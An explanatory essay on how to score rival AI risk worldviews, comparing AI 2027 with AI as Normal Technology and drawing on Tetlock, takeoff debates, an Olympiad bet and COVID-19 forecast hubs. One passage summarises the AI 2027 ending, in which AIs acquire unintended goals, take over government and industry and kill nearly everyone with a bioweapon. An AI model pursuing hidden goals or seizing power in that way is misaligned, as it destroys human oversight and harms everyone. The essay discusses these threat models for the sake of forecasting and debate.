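# Scoring competing AI risk worldviews instead of individual forecasters

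## What is an AI risk worldview, and why score it instead of the people who hold it?

The field of AI risk studies how artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm, including the death of everyone. Some people in the field expect AI far more capable than any human within a few years, and think it might well take control. Others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with harms that ordinary institutions can mostly manage. One way to decide whom to believe is to ask forecasters for probabilities, wait for events, and see who did well. Another is to grade the competing views of the world that those probabilities come from.

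A worldview is a connected set of causal assumptions about how AI develops and affects society, from which someone can draw predictions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a broader definition that also includes vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and possibly values. They think these parts support each other, so if their own view is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong. That is a decent reason to judge a worldview as a whole.

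A forecast is much narrower than a worldview, since it gives a single probability on a single question. The forecaster who makes it may hold a worldview loosely or combine parts of several.

A scenario, meaning a detailed story of one way things could go, is also easy to confuse with the worldview behind it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote a well-known AI scenario, explained the problem to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Suppose every month carries a 3% chance of some wild event. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome each month will never include one, yet the chance of getting through five years without any is only about 16%. Lifland and his co-writers therefore included specific surprises, each of which they considered unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with. Grading a scenario line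 by line mostly penalises its writers for being specific.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years or decades. A threat model is an account of the causal path by which AI would cause serious harm. "A terrorist gets a chatbot to help design a virus" is at least the start of a threat model, but "AI is dangerous" isn't one because it describes no causal path.

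### Two worldviews

Lifland's scenario is "AI 2027", which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its central causal claim concerns AI research automation, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the best engineer's coding work on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. They guess that coding then goes about 100 times faster, but that research as a whole speeds up only about fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose which ones are worth running.

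But a fivefold speedup is enough to bring forward the next milestone, an AI as good as the best human researcher at the entire job. Kokotajlo and Lifland think such an AI would make progress 25 times faster than humans alone. They put the speedup at 250 times for an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 times for superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Without AI help, humans would need roughly 4, 19 and 95 years to cross the three gaps between these milestones, on the median estimates. With AI doing the work, the median for all three together is about a year. The uncertainty is wide. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

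The worldview also includes a threat model. In the ending that the writers consider more likely, the AIs develop goals that nobody intended. The leading company sees warning signs but keeps racing because China is only months behind. The AIs build successors that share their goals and come to run government and industry. In 2030, once they can survive without people, they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. Scott Alexander, another co-author, warns in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that if developers do manage to control the AIs, power may end up with a few dozen technology oligarchs and officials. So one worldview can include more than one threat model, and someone could accept the research loop while doubting both.

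The rival view, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), is that AI's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it. In Narayanan's slides, a technology passes through four stages: new methods, products, early adoption, and adaptation, when people and organisations rearrange themselves around it. A language model belongs to the first stage and a code editor built on it to the second. Each stage has its own speed limits, such as regulation, habit, and the danger of errors in places like hospitals. An AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design, since they lie outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore barely discuss self-improvement. They also argue that people can keep advanced AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

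Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's impact will be slow even when capabilities grow fast, so they don't think people should adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough.

The two camps have argued directly about this. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases as a reason to expect caution. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the "AI 2027" team replies that the most eager adopters set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, whatever their hospitals had officially bought. I think most readers will find the team's other argument stronger. It is that hospitals hardly matter to their story, because the loop runs inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools at once. The two camps could agree about every hospital and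 still disagree about whether that loop can carry AI to superintelligence, and whether superintelligence could then overcome the barriers outside those companies.

### Grading a probability

Grading forecasts requires a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by stating what they truly believe. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

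Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Ann says 90% every time, Ben says 70%, and seven of the ten events happen. Ann's penalty is 0.01 on each of the seven events that happen and 0.81 on each of the three that don't, for an average of 0.25. Ben's penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Ben's lower average is the better score, and Ann would have done just as well by answering 50% to everything. If Ann privately believed 70% but said 90% to sound impressive, she would have scored better by reporting what she believed.

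Ben is also well calibrated, meaning the things he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Ann's record is the more realistic one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that when political experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

But a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% can be perfectly calibrated and still tell you very little, as Tetlock (2015) explained in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Good forecasters also need discrimination, which means giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

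### Why grade the worldview

Grading Ann and Ben mixes what they believe with how good they are at forecasting. Tetlock's team won a large forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The team found that more accurate forecasters tended to be better at abstract puzzles, be more open-minded, draw finer distinctions between probabilities, and update more often. About an hour of training improved people's probability judgments by roughly 10% over a year. None of these factors has anything to do with AI, so if a careful forecaster who expects slow takeoff beats a sloppy one who expects fast takeoff, we have mainly learned that careful forecasters do better.

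In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, "AI 2027"'s lead author, wrote a forecast of the next five years that Alexander considers astonishingly good. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about its technical predictions but think its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded this. A single grade for Kokotajlo would blend the two kinds of prediction, even though the worldviews disagree about the gap between technical progress and social effect.

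People also change their minds. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. The team changed its dates but kept its story about automated research. A running tally of Kokotajlo's or Lifland's scores would average over several sets of numbers and wouldn't measure how well that story matched events.

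People also use models to argue for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction. They argue that because harm arises at deployment, governments should work on deployment and on resilience, the capacity to absorb surprises. Someone who believes the "AI 2027" scenario would want to intervene much earlier, inside the company, where a committee in the scenario votes on whether to slow down. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, thought that "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase for legal scholars and policy specialists. A legislator who hears the catchphrase gets the causal claim without anyone's forecasting record. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) imagined a remedy in which advocates on each side of a policy debate would state beforehand what outcomes they expect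 and what would make them admit that they were wrong.

### A worldview has no mouth

One objection to scoring worldviews is that a person still has to turn each causal story into a probability, so the score also reflects that person's skill.

People who share a worldview can also give different numbers. When "AI 2027" came out, several of its writers had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, that counts against the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but hardly at all against a co-author who expected 2032. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. They also say their thesis is the causal framework, not any particular impact, and they see little point in writing scenarios of their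 own.

I think worldviews can still be usefully scored, but only on questions where opinions differ less within a worldview than between worldviews. A few years' disagreement among the "AI 2027" writers is small compared with their distance from people who expect timelines of decades. On a question where the writers differ from each other as much as they differ from Narayanan and Kapoor, a score mainly measures the individuals.

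A deeper objection comes from strict relativists, who hold that we may judge a worldview only by its own assumptions. Tetlock responds in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), that this would forbid us even to prefer econometrics to astrology. But he concedes that political disputes often depend on values or on what would have happened otherwise, and that no scoring rule can settle those questions. We can still test whether beliefs match observable events, whether they are consistent, and whether people revise them in response to evidence.

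### Tetlock's comparison of schools of thought

*Expert Political Judgment* reports an early and very large attempt to test whether some schools of thought predict better than others. The idea went back to the 1980s. Tetlock (2007) recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that advisers on the left and the right had both misjudged the last years of the Soviet Union and explained away their mistakes.

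Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that for each question, experts saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining at the next election, and divided ten points of likelihood among them.

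Tetlock then looked for what separated good forecasters from bad ones. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the three groups of factors he examined. Background, such as education, years of experience and access to secrets, made no significant difference, though famous experts did slightly worse. Tetlock measured the content of beliefs on three scales: left to right, idealist to realist, and "doomster" to "boomster", meaning pessimistic to optimistic about human prospects. The first two had no significant effect, and the third had a weak one. Moderates generally forecast better than extremists on all three scales.

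Style of thinking mattered most. Tetlock borrowed his labels for it from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. On a scale where the average expert scores zero, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, worse than random guessing at −0.01. Formulas that simply extended recent trends in each case beat both groups, scoring 0.025 to 0.035, and more elaborate statistical models reached 0.07. Foxes also changed their minds more when events proved them wrong. They moved 59% as far as the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs moved 19%, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of the book.

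If what people believe hardly affects their accuracy, there may be little to measure by scoring worldviews. I take this as a serious warning, but Tetlock's study doesn't settle the matter. A causal theory of AI should commit its holders to some predictions about AI, whereas being left-wing doesn't commit anyone to a figure for a particular country's growth next year. The result also depends on the choice of questions. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2007) that Tetlock had avoided "dumb questions", on which experts would easily have beaten random guessing. Tetlock also scored people first and then grouped them by belief, so differences in skill could easily have hidden the effect of what they believed.

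Some hedgehogs protested that they were right about the long run and that the questions covered too short a period. Tetlock answered that hedgehogs believed such different things that only a few of them could be right. His answer shows that the excuse fails for hedgehogs as a group, but it doesn't show which few were right, which is what we want to know about AI.

More encouragingly, the book also reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' big ideas led them wrong in different directions, so their errors partly cancelled. A single-minded theory can apparently be useful in combination with others even if it predicts poorly on its own.

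By 2015 Tetlock wanted to test the theories themselves. He suggested asking how likely various events would be if one commentator's view of, say, the Iran nuclear agreement were correct, and how likely they would be if the opposing view were correct. In the most ambitious version, two rival camps would each write ten or twenty questions they expected to answer better than their opponents. To win, a camp would have to do better on the other side's questions as well as its own.

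## Do rival worldviews predict different things for the next few years?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop for the two camps. Kapoor, "AI 2027" co-author Thomas Larsen and computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. The participants looked for discriminating questions, meaning questions that will be settled soon and on which rival worldviews give clearly different probabilities. They were surprised when they failed to find the strongly held, near-term disagreements they wanted.

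Carlini then drafted an account of what the camps have in common, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented all their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. This agreement makes it harder to score the worldviews against each other, because two models that give the same probabilities get the same score, whatever happens.

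### What the two camps agreed on

Much of the agreement depends on the phrase "strong AGI". The signers use it for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI arrives, even the "AI 2027" writers expect AI to be a fairly normal technology. They think automating one part of AI research will speed up the research, but not dramatically, because other parts will hold it up. They also think industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, things won't be normal at all, and their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

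The camps also share some dated predictions. They believe that within a few years AI will match or beat experts on most existing AI benchmarks, and that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might do so on every capability benchmark mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expect that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and that people will still do most jobs in early 2029. They also agreed that AIs wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by then, a prediction that now looks wrong.

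The two sides still disagree about how much a benchmark score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could fix software bugs in a test better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect humans to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The "AI 2027" writers think the gap between scores and usefulness is smaller, and they treat some tests of research skill as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. They think AI's strange failures at simple tasks will plausibly go away within five years, and probably within ten.

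The camps also disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, since they think it needs a long feedback loop with the real world. In *Lab vs. Life*, the writer Steve Newman illustrates their view with two systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars, after some 20 years of development, still couldn't take passengers on freeways or in snow when Newman wrote, because each improvement had to be tested on real roads. A company could advance quickly in private if AI research is more like chess, but would have to wait for real-world trials if it is more like driving.

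### How much agreement is that?

Rival worldviews differ less in their predictions for the next few years than they seem to, because "possible" and "probably not" can each describe a wide range of probabilities. One person can give an event a 20% chance and another 80%, and both can agree that it is possible.

The prediction about strong AGI shows how two people can agree that an event probably won't happen and still get very different scores. When the essay came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. The "AI 2027" writers say they only barely agree that it will probably not arrive before 2029. Suppose Kokotajlo gives 40% to strong AGI by the end of 2029 and Narayanan gives 2% (both numbers are invented). If it doesn't arrive by then, their Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.0004. If it does, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.96.

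The failed search showed that the camps had few strongly held disagreements, not that their forecasts were identical. A scoring exercise can work with weaker disagreements if there are enough of them and people write down numbers. One weakness of the invented example is that Lifland, whose median is 2035, would presumably give much less than 40%. A good part of the gap would therefore reflect Kokotajlo's own dates rather than the worldview he shares with Lifland.

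### Why views that part later can match now

Some of the agreement is real, and simple arithmetic shows how it can arise. In one future, a world economy of size 100 grows by 3% a year forever. In the other, the same economy also contains an AI sector that produces 0.01 at the start and triples its output every year. The second future adapts an example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, in which AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output.

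| Year | Steady 3% growth | The same, plus AI output that triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 106 | 106 |
| 4 | 113 | 113 |
| 6 | 119 | 127 |
| 8 | 127 | 192 |
| 10 | 134 | 725 |

After four years the two economies differ by less than 1%, which an economist could easily attribute to measurement error. After ten years one is more than five times the size of the other. A forecaster who believed in the second future would earn almost no credit by year 4 on questions about the size of the economy.

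But someone who measured AI output by itself would have seen it triple every year from the beginning. The choice of question therefore matters a great deal, because a small, fast-growing part of the economy barely changes totals such as economic output or employment until it has become large.

"AI 2027" also gives its own reason to expect an ordinary-looking start, since progress in its scenario accelerates dramatically only once AIs fully automate AI research. The camps disagree about whether full automation will ever happen and what would happen afterward, so a question that resolves earlier can test this disagreement only indirectly.

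### Turning takeoff into a measurable claim

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the argument about takeoff much more precise. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling happens with no complete four-year doubling before it.

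Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At roughly the recent rate of 3% or 4%, doubling takes around 20 years. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the most dramatic economic event in history. The second economy in the table counts as slow by his test because it grows to 2.8 times its year 5 size by year 9, before its first one-year doubling between years 9 and 10.

Christiano reasons that people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the better one. A slightly worse version of world-changing AI would be enormously valuable, so people would use it widely, and it would noticeably affect the economy years before world-changing AI arrived.

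Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, rejects this. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says he mainly expects growth to stay around 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies, without a four-year doubling first. One reason he gives is that regulation and inertia block most uses of AI that is merely very good. He points out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that nearly all the remaining delay was bureaucratic. He also thinks technologies often have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, raising the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

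Christiano answers that big jumps are common where few people have tried hard, as when a large company takes over a problem that lone programmers had been working on. He expects such jumps to be rare once an industry has spent trillions of dollars and made the easy improvements.

People who disagree about catastrophe can agree about economic growth over the next few years, and vice versa. Yudkowsky expects slow adoption and on-trend growth before strong AGI, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though he thinks AI will end in extinction and they don't. Christiano, the moderate on takeoff, instead predicts a visible surge in output.

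Yudkowsky and Christiano both noticed that the output test is a poor question to score, because the event that would prove Yudkowsky right would also kill him. They looked for a prediction that would resolve earlier. Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any disaster. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve but said his model didn't rule it out.

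They also discussed Codex, OpenAI's new coding model at the time. Christiano suggested that its value might start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. The two forecasts differ in how widely they spread probability. Christiano should score better when progress is smooth, because he concentrated his probability there. Yudkowsky should gain when something strange happens, provided that he gave strange things a definite probability beforehand, which he was reluctant to do.

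Another definition doesn't use economic output. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 25% chance that this takes under a year, 50% under three years, and 80% under ten. Regulation can slow economic growth without changing this measure. But someone has to judge which tasks AI "could readily automate", and the two camps disagree about that whenever AI does well on a benchmark and badly at work.

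### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question with a date on it, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI that existed before the contest could win a gold medal within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, with a rule for deciding which problem counted.

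The wording of the bet had caused some trouble. Yudkowsky had originally talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and set aside a requirement that the AI be open source. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on it, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on the stricter condition that the AI came before the contest.

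In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano's other forecast did better on that year's exam. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* explains that AI systems solved five of the six problems, all easier than the hardest problem Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved. The sixth was much harder, and no AI solved it. Christiano had worried about this sort of luck, because an AI had four chances at gold and in some years a contestant can win it without solving the hardest problems.

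Both men thought gold was unlikely. If they had written a joint essay in 2022, they could have listed "AI will probably not win Olympiad gold by 2025" as a point of agreement. That would have left out the difference between 8% and 16%, which was the only thing that made the result informative about their views.

Christiano's forecast for Olympiad gold by 2025 mostly didn't follow from his view of takeoff. He had said less than 4% before he looked at past problems and medal cutoffs, and he raised the figure because of what he found there. He described the forecast as largely a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Little money had gone into automated theorem proving, so a sudden jump there was compatible with his belief that crowded industries progress smoothly. There was also hardly any trend to extrapolate. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff,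 actually”* points out that Christiano expected both a later arrival of advanced AI and a smoother one. Those are separate claims, and his low odds on gold fit the first much better than the second.

Yudkowsky's 16% is less closely tied to his worldview. If you think progress comes in jumps and the future is hard to predict, you should hesitate to call a specific breakthrough nearly impossible. That is a reason to give a higher probability than Christiano, but 10% or 30% would fit just as well. Christiano suspected that most people who worked in deep learning would give an even higher probability than Yudkowsky, presumably without sharing his ideas about takeoff.

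The bet was a fair contest between Christiano and Yudkowsky as forecasters but a poor test of their theories. Christiano said a win for Yudkowsky might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than slow, smooth scaling. Yet the winning system may not fit that explanation. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that it didn't rely on narrow, task-specific methods. Christiano also withdrew an early suggestion that observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him after a win, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

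### Four models of automated research

Questions about the mechanism the worldviews disagree on are more likely to distinguish between them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on the CSET workshop, describes four models of what happens as AI takes over more of AI research.

In the explosion model, AI at first does a small part of AI development and raises productivity by perhaps 20%. Better AI then does more of the work, which produces still better AI, and the speedup grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but progress is so quick that AI soon does those too, and human involvement drops towards zero. This is roughly the "AI 2027" scenario.

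The fizzle model begins the same way, with AI doing more and more of the research, but improvements get harder to find faster than AI speeds up the research. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the gaps between generations shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to about 7, and progress explodes. If each takes three times as much, the gaps grow from 12 months to 18 and then to 27, even though AI has automated just as much of the research.

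The bottleneck model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. When AI speeds up 80% of research by a factor of 100, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times faster, because people still do the other 20% at the old speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that coding 100 times faster would speed up research about fivefold has much the same shape. They expect AI to take over the remaining work soon afterwards. In the bottleneck model it never does, perhaps because it can't come up with whole new research programmes.

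The same formula helps explain why we can learn so little from the early years. Even if AI completes the automated tasks instantly, automating half of research only doubles its speed. Automating 90% makes it 10 times faster, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from the last few tasks, so the explosion and the bottleneck look alike for a long time.

In the expanding pie model, the list of tasks keeps growing. After AI automates some activities, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it. CSET adapted its drawings of this model and the bottleneck model from a post by Kapoor, so they give a fair idea of what someone in the normal-technology camp expects inside an AI company.

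No single measurement separates all four worldviews. Rapid growth in research output would count against a fizzle, but it would fit either an explosion or an expanding pie. Telling those two apart requires data on how researchers spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking this, along with how many researchers companies employ and how much research spending goes on capital such as computing. If staff numbers hold steady while the work changes completely, the pie is probably expanding. If researchers keep working on the same few hard-to-automate tasks, that looks more like a bottleneck.

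Output is also easy to misread, because AI companies keep buying more chips, which produce more results even if research methods don't improve. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If that amount falls faster and faster, progress in the methods is accelerating.

Questions about the gap between benchmark scores and real use also need careful wording. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Questions about the number of users and the hours of use could therefore favour different camps at the same time. For AI research, the useful comparison is between scores on research benchmarks and the work that companies hand over to AI without close checking.

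The workshop's participants warned that such evidence may not settle the dispute, but they still thought it well worth collecting. CSET's report lists indicators without specifying what each model implies for every one. Some implications follow fairly directly from the mechanisms, but the entries on benchmarks are the most speculative.

| What to watch | Explosion | Fizzle | Bottleneck | Expanding pie |
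|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of human task | Few, and AI soon takes them over | Few | Few; people keep the same hard tasks | Many, and more keep appearing |
| Human share of research work | Falls towards zero | Falls a long way | Stops falling once only the hard tasks remain | Stays substantial as the work changes |
| Growth of research output, allowing for extra computing power | Keeps accelerating | Slows even though AI does most of the work | Rises, then settles at a pace that people limit | Can be very fast, but still depends on people |
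| Gap between benchmark scores and real use in AI research | Closes | May close, but scores and usefulness both level off | Stays wide if benchmarks mostly cover the tasks AI can do | Narrows on old tasks and opens again on new ones |

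## How did the COVID-19 hubs compare unlike models?

In the spring of 2020, models of COVID-19 disagreed about as widely as AI worldviews do now. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) recall in *Enhancing long-term forecasting* that some models predicted millions of deaths in the United States within months, while others predicted that the pandemic would end by May. The models also worked in different ways. A mechanistic model represents the process of infection, typically by moving people from "susceptible" to "infected" to "recovered or dead". A statistical model finds patterns in case or death counts and extends them, without representing how people catch the disease.

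In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It collected forecasts from many kinds of models and scored them on the same questions.

### How the Forecast Hub worked

The organisers chose the questions, such as how many COVID-19 deaths California would report in each of the next four weeks. They told the teams in advance that they would check the answers against Johns Hopkins University's published counts. Teams submitted new forecasts every week by a fixed deadline.

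Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, ranging from 1% to 99%. If a team's 90% quantile for California was 500, the team thought there was a 90% chance of 500 deaths or fewer. Together, the quantiles described how likely the team considered different ranges of outcomes. Any model can produce such numbers, so the teams didn't have to agree about what was driving the epidemic.

The hubs kept every forecast, with its date, in a public archive. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that the vast majority of COVID-19 models couldn't be included in its comparison because the groups behind them hadn't published dated forecasts. A team with several versions of a model also had to name one beforehand as its official entry, so that it couldn't later point to whichever version happened to do best.

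The hub also ran a baseline, a simple forecast that a serious model should beat. Its median for every coming week was last week's number of deaths, and its uncertainty was based on how much the count had changed from week to week.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

The Brier score handles yes-or-no questions, but a death count can take many values. The hub therefore used the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It starts from the score for a single interval. Suppose a forecaster gives a range from *l* to *u* and a probability α that the outcome will land outside it, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval. The interval score (IS) is

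IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome missed the range)

Forecasters pay for a wide range, and they pay for a miss. The same miss costs more if they were surer of the range. The full score combines *K* intervals with the median *m*, where *y* is the outcome:

WIS = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + sum over all intervals of (α/2) × IS] / (*K* + ½)

The hub used 11 intervals for deaths, but one is enough to see how the formula works. Suppose two models forecast next week's deaths and the outcome is 150.

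| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 130 |
| 50% interval | 80 to 120 | 90 to 170 |
| Width of the interval | 40 | 80 |
| Penalty for missing it | 4 × 30 = 120 | 0 |
| Interval score | 160 | 80 |
| WIS | (25 + 40) / 1.5 = 43.3 | (10 + 20) / 1.5 = 20 |

Lower scores are better, so model B did better than model A. If the outcome had been 100, model A would have scored 6.7 and model B 23.3. A narrow range improves the score when the outcome falls inside it. Like the Brier score, WIS is a proper scoring rule.

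WIS also gives credit for being close. Bracher and colleagues compare it with the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In their example, one forecast is vague and centred near 60, another is sharper and centred near 80, and the outcome is 190, far above both. The vague forecast gets the better logarithmic score because it gave slightly more probability to such an extreme result, but the sharper one gets the better WIS because it was nearer. A hospital manager ordering beds would presumably prefer WIS. But Bracher and colleagues cite an argument that scores like the logarithmic one are better suited to inference, and deciding which worldview is true is a form of inference.

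### What happened with deaths

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) graded 28 models on 79 weeks of forecasts for 55 locations. Eighteen beat the baseline. The best was the hub's own ensemble, which combined the other models' forecasts into one, for most of the period by taking the median of all their predictions at each quantile. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, for a relative score of 0.61. The two best individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64, and the worst scored 3.17.

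The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Every model was the best at some place and time, including those with poor average scores. Many were also badly overconfident. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but one model's intervals did so only 31% of the time, compared with 90% for the ensemble's.

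Average scores were hard to compare because teams skipped weeks and places. Suppose one team forecasts only in quiet summer weeks and averages a WIS of 10, while another forecasts all year and averages 40. The summer team looks four times better, but if the year-round team averaged 8 in those same summer weeks, it did better on average over the weeks they both forecast.

Cramer and colleagues therefore compared models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both had made. In the example, the summer team's ratio against its rival is 10/8, or 1.25. Each model gets such a ratio against every other model, and its overall standing is the geometric mean of those ratios (the *N*th root of the product of all *N*). Cramer and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the baseline equals exactly 1, which produced the 0.61.

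This adjusts for the difficulty of the questions a team attempted, but it can't show how the team would have done on the ones it missed. In the hub's separate contest on case numbers, a model called LNQ-ens1 did better than all the others on most measures. Its forecasts ended in June 2021, just before the Delta wave, which most other models forecast badly.

### Why the ensemble didn't do even better

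Combining models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) point out that the ensemble's median forecasts of deaths were only about 1% more accurate than those of the best single model. In a selection of the hub's case models, they found that the average correlation between any two models' errors was about 0.6. When they sorted the models into four groups, the correlation within groups was 0.91, so the hub's dozens of models provided only a few distinct kinds of forecast.

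Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. If *N* equally good, unbiased models have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

times the error of one model. For 28 models with unrelated errors, this is 0.19. With a correlation of 0.6 it is 0.78, and four models with the same correlation already get to 0.84. (Dudley and Eisenberg's own figure for unrelated errors is much rosier, because they divide the error by 28 when they should divide by its square root.)

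In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in practice. They recombined models from a sister hub in Europe, and most of the improvement came from the first three or four. They recommend using about four to six. However, mixing mechanistic and statistical models gave no clear advantage over using one type, which counts somewhat against Dudley and Eisenberg's advice to seek out variety. These labels may be a poor guide to how models go wrong.

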